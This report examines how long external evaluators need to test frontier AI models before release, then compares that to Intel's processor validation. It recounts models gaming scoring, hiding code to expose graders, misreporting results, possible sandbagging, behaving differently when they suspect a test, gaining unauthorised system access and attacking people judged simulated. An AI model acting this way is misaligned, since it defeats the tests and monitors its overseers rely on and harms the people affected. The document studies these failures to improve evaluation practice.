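Deeper access to a model can sometimes replace many test runs. Some developers can show evaluators log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. An evaluator can then calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly instead of asking the same question thousands of times. Charnock and colleagues recommend this to get statistically stronger results from fewer samples. This method probably helps less with long tasks, which can go wrong in too many ways to list.

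### Long tasks and human participants

More computers let an evaluator run more tasks at once, but they do not make any single task finish sooner. If a model works on a task for a week, each round of testing takes at least a week. An evaluator with four weeks could run at most four rounds, and running all four would leave no time between them to read the results or improve the prompts. Splitting the task into parts would be quicker, but the evaluator would miss errors that build up from one part to the next.

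Long tasks also take time to prepare. METR's higher estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than 270 hours, is based on how long tasks would take a skilled person. Timing one person on such a task would take almost seven working weeks. Evaluators can do that before a model arrives, but they have to start again with harder tasks once the old ones become too easy for models.

Trials with human participants have a similar minimum length. The Frontier Model Forum describes one design in which novices attempt a safe imitation of the steps in a biological attack. Some can use the model, and others have only ordinary online resources. The difference in their success rates shows how much the model helps.

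These trials need many people. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% with it. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, they need about 60 people in each group. All 120 could work at the same time if the laboratory had enough space and supervisors. But if the procedure took six weeks, the trial would take six weeks plus the time for recruitment, training and grading. A developer with a two-month release cycle could be close to launching the next model when the results came in.

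The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and doubts that they are feasible, or even useful, for every model. It suggests running them periodically to assess overall risk. It also advises caution when a trial finds no effect, because a larger sample or a slightly different scenario might have revealed one.

### What the standards ask for

Appendix 3.4 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can follow voluntarily to comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for "time to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse the model evaluations". The amount of time depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that is "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks include help with weapons of mass destruction,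 large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control over a model and harmful manipulation.

This provision covers the developer's own testers as well as external evaluators. The appendix also requires enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, so it addresses both parts of the formula. But the 20 days are only an example, so developers could argue for less in a particular case. The period also includes time to design tests, and evaluators could do some of that work before the final model exists.

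The Code allows developers to run lighter tests during development, such as automated ones, without following the appendix. It also does not require them to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

A developer does not need external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. These conditions could cover many minor releases, but a model that clearly advances dangerous capabilities should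 not qualify.

The developer can also proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The other standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes SecureBio. As Chen quotes it, "at least 20 business days are often necessary" to complete the stages of an evaluation for "substantially novel systems". "Necessary" is stronger than the Code's "appropriate", but the sentence applies to a narrower set of models, and "often" allows exceptions. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, states in its reports how long it had access and, if that was too short, how this probably affected its risk judgement.

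The recommended 20 business days are 28 calendar days. The 30,000 eight-hour runs in the earlier example would take 20 calendar days, leaving eight for all the sequential work. The recommended period is therefore barely long enough to establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 on long tasks, even with 500 runs going at once, day and night.

The Frontier Model Forum gives shorter times. It says automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and it considers them sufficient for many models that are only slightly better than their predecessors. A bottleneck assessment, which tests for a specific ability that attackers currently lack, takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, or longer if the first results call for deeper investigation or more expert advice.

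These estimates do not necessarily contradict the 20-day figure. The Forum was describing capability assessments by developers, whose staff have much less to negotiate and can prepare their tools in advance. It left out tests of new safeguards, alignment tests and outside assessments. Developers and evaluators also have an interest in the answer, since short evaluations suit developers' launch schedules and long ones give evaluators more time to work.

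### What evaluators gain from a longer window

According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators who have one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and attacks, run public benchmarks and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually cannot design new tests, adapt existing ones, build scaffolding for the model or repeat tests that failed. With more time, they can do these things and collect enough samples to reduce statistical noise.

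With more time, evaluators may use better elicitation to reveal a dangerous ability that a quick test missed, or repeat a test and find that an alarming result came from a fault in the test. A developer that expects its model to be safe can therefore also benefit from a longer evaluation.

Charnock and colleagues based their conclusions on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, not on an experiment that gave the same evaluators one week with a model and then four. They also assumed that the number of staff stays constant, so a longer window means more hours of expert work as well as more elapsed time. Hiring more people might therefore provide some of the same benefit. Twenty people working for one week provide as many working days as five people working for four, but they cannot fit in as many successive rounds of elicitation.

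Developers can partly compensate for a short evaluation window by giving evaluators deeper access or more information about the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that this helps only up to a point, because evaluators need time to use what they receive. A detailed account of the training data is of little use to an evaluator with three days to test the model. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 business days even for the most basic of their three access levels, which they consider suitable for minor updates. As of January 2026, they had found no sign that any frontier company had given external evaluators more than 20 business days.

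The authors acknowledge that longer windows have drawbacks. The developer's staff must supervise the evaluators for longer, and the release may slip. The model may also change so much during the 20 days that the results no longer apply to the released version. A developer could avoid this by leaving the finished model unchanged for the whole period, but that would make a delay more likely.

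## What has short testing missed, and would more time have helped?

Evaluators have missed faults or left work undone before several releases, but lack of time was only sometimes the reason. Apollo Research could not build the experiments it needed before Claude Opus 4.6 launched, so it did not assess the model. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol was unclear, but another month of running the same tasks would not have clarified it. More time helps most when evaluators can use it to build better tests.

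### Where evaluators ran out of time

Chen records that Apollo received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026). But the model recognised the tests so often that its good behaviour was weak evidence of alignment. Apollo expected better experiments to take "a significant amount of time" to develop, so it gave no formal assessment.

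Apollo did assess GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on the same day as Opus 4.6. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past assessments, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost perfectly on tests of how well it could sabotage AI research and outperformed the human baselines. So Apollo had working tests and people to run them, but it judged that Opus 4.6 needed new tests. Two or three extra days would probably not have been enough.

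METR estimated that o3 could complete software tasks about 1.5 hours long with a 50% success rate. According to its statement in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had tried only simple scaffolds in a short time and expected more elicitation to raise the scores, so the estimate was probably too low and a longer window could have improved it. In 2024, METR had six days to test o1-preview and could not put a confident upper limit on the model's abilities.

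More time would have helped less with METR's other concern about o3, that it might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. METR saw no sign of this in o3's outputs, but a model could sandbag without leaving any. OpenAI's system card for o3 notes that reliable detection would probably require analysis of the model's internal reasoning, and an evaluator needs the developer's permission to see that reasoning.

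METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its attempts. In 5 of 24 runs of a task to speed up a program for graphics chips, o3 tampered with the scoring, for instance by altering the timer so that its program seemed extremely fast. After the release, METR investigated further for *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its staff picked out runs with suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks and read them by hand. This added detail to a problem that METR had already reported, so short testing had not missed it altogether.

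The best-known argument for much longer testing windows comes from GPT-4. Testers had up to six months with the model and found dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to people who spoke to the Financial Times (relayed by Windows Central and TechBriefly, 2025). METR's four weeks with GPT-5, the longest documented window for a recent model, would have ended well before that point.

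Suppose that a team is equally likely to make such a discovery on any day, and that it takes 60 days on average. The chance of making it within *d* days is then:

1 − e^(−*d*/60)

If the capability takes an average of 60 days to find, the chance of finding it is 12% in eight days, 37% in 28 days and 95% in 180 days. But a single anonymous account is not enough to establish that average. The accounts do not identify the capability or explain why it took so long to find. The testers were exploring an unfamiliar kind of model, and an automated test might now find the same ability in hours. They may also have received newer versions during testing, in which case the first version may not have had the ability.

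### Faults found after release

A fault found just after launch would be better evidence for longer testing if an evaluator had planned the test that revealed it but had run out of time to do it. There seems to be no clear public case of this. The closest is the UK institute's unfinished work on Claude Fable 5, but the institute had found the jailbreak before launch and was only trying to make it reliable.

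An outside researcher found a different problem with Fable 5.2 within two days of its release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used an environment that tempts models to cheat, and Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

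Fable 5.2 also seemed more honest than it was. It cheated in only about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, a third of the rate for Claude Opus 5.5. At first peralice thought the grading software had flagged some of those runs by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its work were so convincing. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported numbers in its own code. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. An evaluator with even a short access window could have run the same test before launch, but nothing suggests that anyone planned to.

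Anthropic missed one fault for seven months even though it had the evidence. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a hacking evaluation that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic released the finished model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and had found three similar incidents by late July, but it missed this one because it had left a set of transcripts out of the search. Staff discovered it in August while preparing records for METR.

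Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The earlier disclosures had already contributed to Anthropic's decision to rate the alignment risk of Mythos 5.1 as "low" rather than "very low". A longer access window would have helped with the January incident only if someone had used it to check the right transcripts.

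### When a model cheats

METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol came from the way it measures ability. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the time a person needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the curve as a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as:

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

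Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model in the same setup. METR's estimate of *h* depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs.

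| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | outside the range METR can measure reliably |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks, which matter most for estimating a long horizon. METR had few long tasks to begin with. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

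Running the same tasks again could narrow each interval, but it could not show which treatment is right. If a model cheats on a task every time, 100 more runs will not produce an honest attempt. With a few more weeks, METR could close the loopholes, reword the instructions and repeat the affected tasks. METR believes the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so this might work, although a capable model may then find new loopholes.

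Detecting cheating also takes work. UK AISI revised its cheating monitor several times and checked it against examples its staff had identified by hand. It still treats the rates it detects as minimums, because the monitor may miss some cases.

METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol on evidence other than its own time-horizon test, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art and that the model could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. These conclusions may well be right, but METR's test did little to support them.

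METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed the model's misbehaviour and shared examples. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Fable 5.2's misreported numbers show why a low cheating rate should be checked further. METR says that an ordinary pre-release evaluation, however long, cannot rule out this kind of evasion, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

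### When a model suspects a test

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on the UK institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs in one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model can consider that possibility without believing it or behaving differently, so the figure does not mean that 96% of the results are wrong.

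Anthropic tried to measure when evaluation awareness affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a second model scored how much awareness of a test had shaped a choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little about whether this made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

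Counting only the cases in which a model mentions a test can be misleading about how often it recognizes one. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in the UK institute's tests, Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Disclosures alone would have suggested that awareness was falling, even though the identification rate rose.

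Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six behaved less safely in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Giving the model the correct objective and giving it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. This may help explain peralice's result, since the added line mentioned both a benchmark and its subject, agent behaviour.

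*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in the UK institute's replays of a security incident, Mythos 5 often attacked people after reasoning on invalid grounds that they were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure despite this reasoning.

Extra days of the same tests would not solve this problem, because a model that identifies nearly every run as a possible test will do the same with the additional runs. More realistic tests might help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has chances to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 could still distinguish evaluations from real use when the researchers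 asked them to, so evaluators would have to keep improving the scenarios. They could do much of this between releases, using models already public.

Evaluators can also reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested by adjusting its internal activity during the test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need the access to do this themselves. Hsu and Arnesen's method requires records of real use, which outsiders rarely have. So for Opus 4.6, Apollo may have needed both more time and deeper access.

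### When the tests are too easy

Anthropic uses some benchmarks to rule out dangerous abilities: if a model scores low enough, the company can conclude that it is below the relevant threshold. Opus 4.6 scored too high for Anthropic to rule out the ability to automate AI research this way, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, even with tools that would soon be available. Some thought it could come close with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

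A survey of 16 people is weak evidence for such a decision. Even if they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, their unanimous answer would be consistent with up to 17% of researchers disagreeing (1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17). They also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release decision but thought the process behind it was breaking down.

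Running the easy benchmarks for more days would only make the model's scores more precise. Evaluators could make better use of the time by improving the scaffolding. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 performed more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the standard one. Harder benchmarks would also help, but they can take months to build, and evaluators can build them without access to the new model. The shortage of hard tests is therefore due more to how much work evaluators did beforehand than to how long they had to test the model before launch.

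### Are short windows enough for small updates?

Many releases only slightly improve on an earlier model, and fully evaluating each one could take staff away from riskier models. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.8, it relied partly on its results for the stronger Mythos Preview and concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low with its existing safeguards. If evaluators have already studied a stronger model in depth, a few days of automated tests may be enough to confirm that a weaker one cannot do more.

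That argument works less well for alignment, because a small rise in test scores does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the capability frontier either, yet Anthropic rated its alignment risk higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by only 69 days but responded very differently to peralice's added line.

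A series of small updates can also add up to a large one. If five successive models each score 5% higher than the last, the fifth scores 28% higher than the model before the series. An evaluator who compares each model only with the one before it could approve every update without examining the total change. Comparing each new model with the last one that received a full evaluation would avoid this.

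A single update can be larger than its version number suggests. In a biology and materials exercise, graders estimated how long people would need to reproduce the teams' results without the model: 15 working days for Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considered the overall improvement modest and thought this release was unlikely to have crossed a dangerous threshold. But he doubted that Anthropic's method would identify the release that does cross one in advance. If each update had a 2% chance of crossing a threshold unnoticed, five updates a year would bring the annual chance to about 10%.

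### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study that varies the access window and counts what evaluators find. Comparisons between past evaluations cannot replace such a study, because too much else changed. For example, METR was more confident in its results for GPT-5, after three weeks, than for o1-preview, after six days. But METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) attributes much of that confidence to AI review of GPT-5's reasoning and to OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the evaluation.

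A controlled study would need models with known faults, so that researchers could count how many the evaluators missed. The researchers could train existing models to have faults such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour or a tendency to underperform in chemistry. They would also include models without planted faults to measure false alarms. Evaluators would not know which models had faults or how many to look for. The study would not delay a launch, because none of the models would be awaiting release.

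The researchers would then randomly assign teams to windows of, say, three, ten or 20 working days, with the same tools, usage caps and level of access. They would also have to separate the effect of a longer window from the effect of more hours of work, which they could do by comparing four people who each work for five days with one person who works for 20.

The study might need only 24 teams, eight for each of three window lengths. Suppose that teams with a short window find 40% of the planted faults, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 70% with a longer one. At the usual 5% significance threshold, they would need about 42 independent searches per group. If each team looks for ten faults, its results will not be independent, because a skilled team tends to find more of everything. With a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same team, the correction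 for repeated tasks multiplies the requirement by 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, which gives about 80 searches, or eight teams, per group.

Recruiting 24 skilled teams would still be difficult, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. As an easier first step, evaluators could record the date of every significant finding, and researchers could count how many came after the third, tenth or 20th working day. The count would probably exaggerate what a short window misses, because teams plan around their deadlines. A team with four weeks may spend the first three days connecting its tools, while a team with only three days would start by trying the most obvious attacks.

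## How did chip makers test new processors on a fixed schedule?

From about 2007, Intel aimed to release new processors roughly once a year, although each new design took its engineers three or four years. They started testing when they started designing, ran several projects at once and limited how much changed from one product to the next. Testers also had a long period, which AI developers don't have, when the chip's logic was nearly complete but other engineers were still working on its physical layout.

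### From design code to shipped chip

A processor begins as an architecture, a plan of the instructions it will carry out and its main parts. Engineers turn the plan into design code, which describes what each part of the chip does at every tick of its clock. Software can use this code to simulate the chip, so testing can start long before a chip exists. Other engineers convert the code into circuits, lay them out and check that signals arrive in time. At tape-out, the company sends the finished design to a factory, which makes the first samples. Testers run the samples, engineers correct the faults, and the company ships the chip once a version is good enough.

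Testing before tape-out is called pre-silicon validation, and testing the physical chip is called post-silicon validation. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) gives typical figures for an Intel processor with a new internal design. More than 500 engineers work for two to three years before tape-out, spending about half that time mainly on what the chip should do and the other half mainly on timing and physical layout. The chip then needs another nine to 12 months of work after tape-out. A separate validation organisation works alongside the designers from the start. It begins with easy checks of basic functions, moves on to deliberately difficult cases and ends with random tests steered towards conditions that earlier tests have missed.

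Simulation is slow. A simulation of the whole Core i7 ran at two to three clock cycles per second, while the finished chip ran at 2.66 billion. At three cycles per second, one computer would need about 28 years to simulate one second of the chip's work. Simulation does let engineers see and control everything inside the design. A sample chip is fast and shows electrical effects that simulations model poorly, but its internal state is mostly hidden, so tracing a failure to its cause is much harder.

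AI models have no equivalent of simulation before tape-out. Nobody can run a model before training it, and once a checkpoint exists, it runs at full speed. All AI evaluation therefore corresponds to the testing chip makers do after the first samples arrive. Intel allowed nine to 12 months for that stage, even after years of simulation.

### How can a three-year project produce a yearly chip?

The stages take 2.75 to 4 years in total, so a company that finished one project before starting the next would release a new design only every three or four years. To release one every year, it has to start a new project every year and keep about three or four under way at once. This requires a lot of staff, but no project's testing has to be cut short because another project is due.

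The same arithmetic applies to AI. A developer that released a model every 60 days and tested each for 180 days would have three models in testing at any time, and each would reach customers six months after it was ready to test. The developer could therefore combine frequent releases with long tests if it paid for enough testers and accepted the six-month delay. Accepting the delay is probably harder, because a rival that tested for only three weeks would have a newer model on sale.

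Chip makers also save time by reusing parts of earlier designs. Microcode, the small built-in programs that carry out complex instructions, accounted for more than 30% of the bugs in Intel's Pentium Pro but less than 14% in the Pentium 4. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) attributes the difference mainly to the Pentium 4 team's reuse of many of the Pentium Pro's algorithms.

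Reuse can also carry mistakes forward. In the Core i7, the design code and the specification used to check it both reused material from an earlier project, and both missed an intended change. Tests of the whole chip caught the fault. Reused tests can be poor too. Earlier Intel projects had relied on an inherited test suite with little documentation and unknown coverage. The Pentium 4 team wrote more than 12,000 new tests instead, and when it ran the old suite as a late cross-check, the suite found nothing of consequence. AI evaluators should be similarly cautious about a clean result on a benchmark inherited from previous releases.

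Intel's best-known way of limiting change was a rule called "tick-tock". In a tick, it moved an existing design to a new manufacturing process with smaller transistors. In a tock, it introduced a new design on a process its factories had already mastered, as Fox Business' *Intel Corp. Officially Kills Tick-Tock* explains. For example, Intel began making its fifth generation of Core processors on its 14-nanometre process in 2014 and released a new design on the same process in 2015. Ticks still included small design changes.

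The rule made failures easier to diagnose because engineers knew whether the process or the design was new. It also lowered the risk to each release. If a new process and a new design each have a 20% chance of causing a serious delay, and the two risks are independent, a product that combines them has a 36% chance of a serious delay (1 − 0.8²). If the company splits them across two products, each product has a 20% chance. The company still takes both risks, but one failure delays only one of the changes.

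Tick-tock ended because new manufacturing processes started to take too long. In mid-2015, Intel admitted that its 10-nanometre process would not go into production at the end of the year as expected. According to eWeek, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that the two previous processes had taken about two and a half years, and that customers cared as much about a predictable schedule as about innovation. Intel therefore added a third 14-nanometre product, Kaby Lake, which improved the performance of the existing design. In early 2016, Intel's *Form 10-K* for the previous year confirmed that the company would use each process for longer while "meeting the yearly market cadence for product introductions". The new sequence was process, architecture, optimisation.

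When the difficult product was late, Intel kept to its yearly schedule by releasing an easier one. The delay came from manufacturing, not testing, but the same approach could work when testing takes longer than expected.

### Testing the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 came out before tick-tock. Bentley, who managed its pre-silicon validation, describes it as an almost entirely new design. It had 42 million transistors and more than a million lines of design code.

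| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | Engineers begin writing design code for separate blocks |
| Spring 1997 | They first assemble the code into a model of the whole chip |
| Mid-1998 | The design code is largely complete |
| December 1999 | Tape-out |
| January 2000 | First packaged samples arrive |
| October 2000 | Intel approves the chip for production shipment |
| November 2000 | Launch |

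The 18 months between mid-1998 and tape-out were especially valuable because testers had a nearly complete design to work on while engineers fixed bugs and reworked parts of the chip that were too slow. The physical design needed that time anyway, so testers could test in depth without delaying tape-out. For an AI model, the comparable gap between the end of training and launch is at most a few months and often much less.

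A long schedule also gave Intel time to build a team. The company started with ten validators from the Pentium Pro project, then hired about 40 people in 1997 and another 20 in 1998, mostly new graduates. At one stage, the team spent a quarter of its effort on recruiting. The team eventually found almost 5,000 of the 7,855 logic bugs that Intel recorded before tape-out. An AI evaluator that learns of a model three weeks before launch has to rely on its existing staff.

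Intel divided the chip into six blocks, which it called clusters. For each one, it built a test environment, software that imitated the rest of the chip so testers could feed the block whatever signals they wanted. It was difficult to control a block that precisely from outside the chip, because the processor reorders its work internally. Testing could also begin as soon as a block had some code, whereas the first mostly working model of the whole chip took more than six months to assemble. Once that model existed, a serious fault in one block did not stop work on the others.

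| How Intel found the bug | Bugs before tape-out |
|---|---|
| Simulating a separate block | 3,411 |
| Simulating the whole chip | 2,398 |
| Reading the design code | 1,554 |
| Formal verification and other methods | 492 |
| Total | 7,855 |

Engineers found 5,809 of these bugs through simulation, 59% of them by simulating blocks separately. They found the other 41% only when they ran the blocks together, even though they had to validate every change at block level first. Some of those bugs may have been findable earlier, but testing only separate blocks would clearly have missed many. Engineers found a fifth of all the bugs by reading the code, but nobody can read an AI model's weights for faults in the same way.

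To find out what their tests had missed, the engineers measured coverage, the share of listed conditions that the tests had reached. A condition might be that a particular buffer is full when a particular request arrives. By tape-out, the tests had reached almost 90% of the almost 2.5 million conditions inside individual units of the chip, and 75% of the more than 250,000 conditions involving several units. Intel therefore taped out with more than 300,000 listed conditions that no test had reached. Kaivola and colleagues explain that coverage usually becomes exceedingly hard to increase at some point well below 100%.

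Coverage measurements also revealed a mistake that the test results alone would not have shown. The 12,000 new tests were supposed to explore everything the instruction set allowed, but they exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the microcode. Many of the untouched paths handled memory faults. The test writers had avoided these slow operations because simulations ran at only about three cycles per second. After the team changed the tests to include them, it found several bugs in previously untested logic.

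AI evaluators are under similar pressure. Evaluators with a week of access have good reason to choose short tasks, so they may miss rare problems in long ones. Intel had a list of all the microcode paths, so it could measure what its testers had avoided. AI evaluators have no such list and would have to notice the gap some other way.

### When was the design ready?

Intel judged readiness for tape-out mainly by the number of cycles run, the coverage gained and the bugs found. When tests find fewer new bugs, the design may be nearly clean, or the tests may be repeatedly checking the same behavior. The first explanation is more plausible if coverage is still rising while new bugs are rare. If coverage has stalled, running millions more cycles may add very little.

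The team also had a longer list of criteria, which it wrote and reviewed more than a year before tape-out. Bentley warns against leaving that work until just before tape-out. Presumably people find it easier to agree on a demanding standard before they know whether meeting it will delay the product.

Passing these criteria did not mean that the chip was ready for customers. The aim was to produce samples that could start an operating system and run applications, so that post-silicon testing could proceed quickly. Intel then took ten months to approve the Pentium 4 for production shipment, a company record for a new design of this kind. Chip makers can tolerate gaps in coverage at tape-out because the chip must pass another release gate before it goes on sale. An AI developer has a similar opportunity if it sets separate conditions for internal deployment and public release, although a misbehaving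 model can do damage inside a company that a faulty sample chip generally cannot.

By tape-out, several thousand computers had simulated 2.384 × 10¹¹ clock cycles. That is surprisingly little time on a real chip:

2.384 × 10¹¹ cycles ÷ 10⁹ cycles per second ≈ 238 seconds

This many cycles would take about four minutes to run at 1 GHz. Bentley gives roughly two minutes, which would be right at 2 GHz. Either way, a sample chip could run more cycles within minutes than Intel had simulated in three years.

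Running more test cycles does not guarantee a chip without bugs. Before Intel had samples of the original Pentium, it ran trillions of cycles using emulation, in which other hardware imitates the chip much faster than software simulation can. The Pentium still shipped with a division error that Intel discovered too late. For the Pentium 4, engineers used mathematical proof to find two arithmetic bugs that random tests would almost certainly have missed. One would have appeared about once in 5 × 10²⁰ random trials.

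### Do chip makers keep to their schedules?

Most chip projects now run late. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and testing chips, surveys the industry every two years with Wilson Research Group. It asks whether the first samples of a chip were good enough to go into production (first-silicon success). If they were not, the company has to correct the design and make new samples (a respin).

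| Survey | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Typical of earlier years | about 30% | about two-thirds |
| 2022 | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 75% |
| 2026 | 5% | most |

The latest success rate comes from Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, which also reports that testing takes up roughly half of project time. The historical rates and the 2024 schedule figure come from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, and the 66% figure for 2022 comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*.

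The fall since 2022 is probably smaller than it looks. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) explains that the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024, so earlier results are not directly comparable with later ones. This change does not affect the drop from 14.4% to 5%. But only 320 of the participants in 2026 worked on the relevant kind of chip, so 5% represents about 16 people. Many participants were working on processors and AI accelerators, which are especially difficult to get right.

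Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another maker of chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. A company that expects several rounds of samples may deliberately leave some problems for post-silicon testing. First-silicon success is therefore a better measure of how much chip makers find before tape-out than of the quality of the chips they sell.

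Siemens points to more than one cause for the decline, including that chips depend increasingly on software and have more parts that affect each other. Testing tools have meanwhile become much more powerful. In April 2026, Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA said they had captured tens of trillions of pre-silicon cycles within days, as Knowles (2026) reported in *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*. That is at least 40 times the Pentium 4's total over three years.

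Faster release schedules may be part of the problem. Matt Graham of Cadence, which also sells design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring enough people for the extra tape-outs. Ashish Darbari, who runs the verification company Axiomise, said his staff regularly find error-handling problems in their first two or three weeks on a project, which he blamed on designers running out of time. Both men sell products or services that would help, so they have an interest in describing a shortage. Still, their accounts closely resemble the complaints from AI evaluators. The chip industry's methods seem to depend on having enough time and staff.

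### What could AI developers copy?

Starting tests early is the easiest of Intel's practices to adopt, and AI developers already do some of it by testing checkpoints. Early results are useful only if developers repeat the tests when the model changes. Changes also introduced bugs at Intel. In a study of how bugs got into the Pentium 4, 9.3% came from changes to the logic or microcode, usually made to fix another bug or a timing problem, and another 2.8% came from features that Intel defined late and sometimes rushed. To catch such bugs, Intel ran a small set of tests on every new version of the whole chip before most engineers could use it. An AI developer could run a similar set on each checkpoint and each change to the safeguards, and keep the slow expert tests for versions that have changed substantially.

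Block-level tests are harder to copy, but parts of an AI product do have clear boundaries. A classifier that screens requests receives text and returns a decision, so testers can attack it before the new model is finished. They can also check separately whether a sandbox blocks internet access or whether a permission system stops an unauthorised command. These tests would not show how a capable model might combine small weaknesses in several parts. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns chip makers of the same problem: a product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if every block is correct and coverage is complete.

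A readiness measure could combine the amount of testing, the share of a published list of scenarios tested, and the number of serious new problems found each week. The UK institute was still extending its jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 when the model launched. Under a rule like Intel's, that would have counted against release, however many tests were complete. Two weeks without new problems would be more reassuring, provided that testers had spent them on new scenarios.

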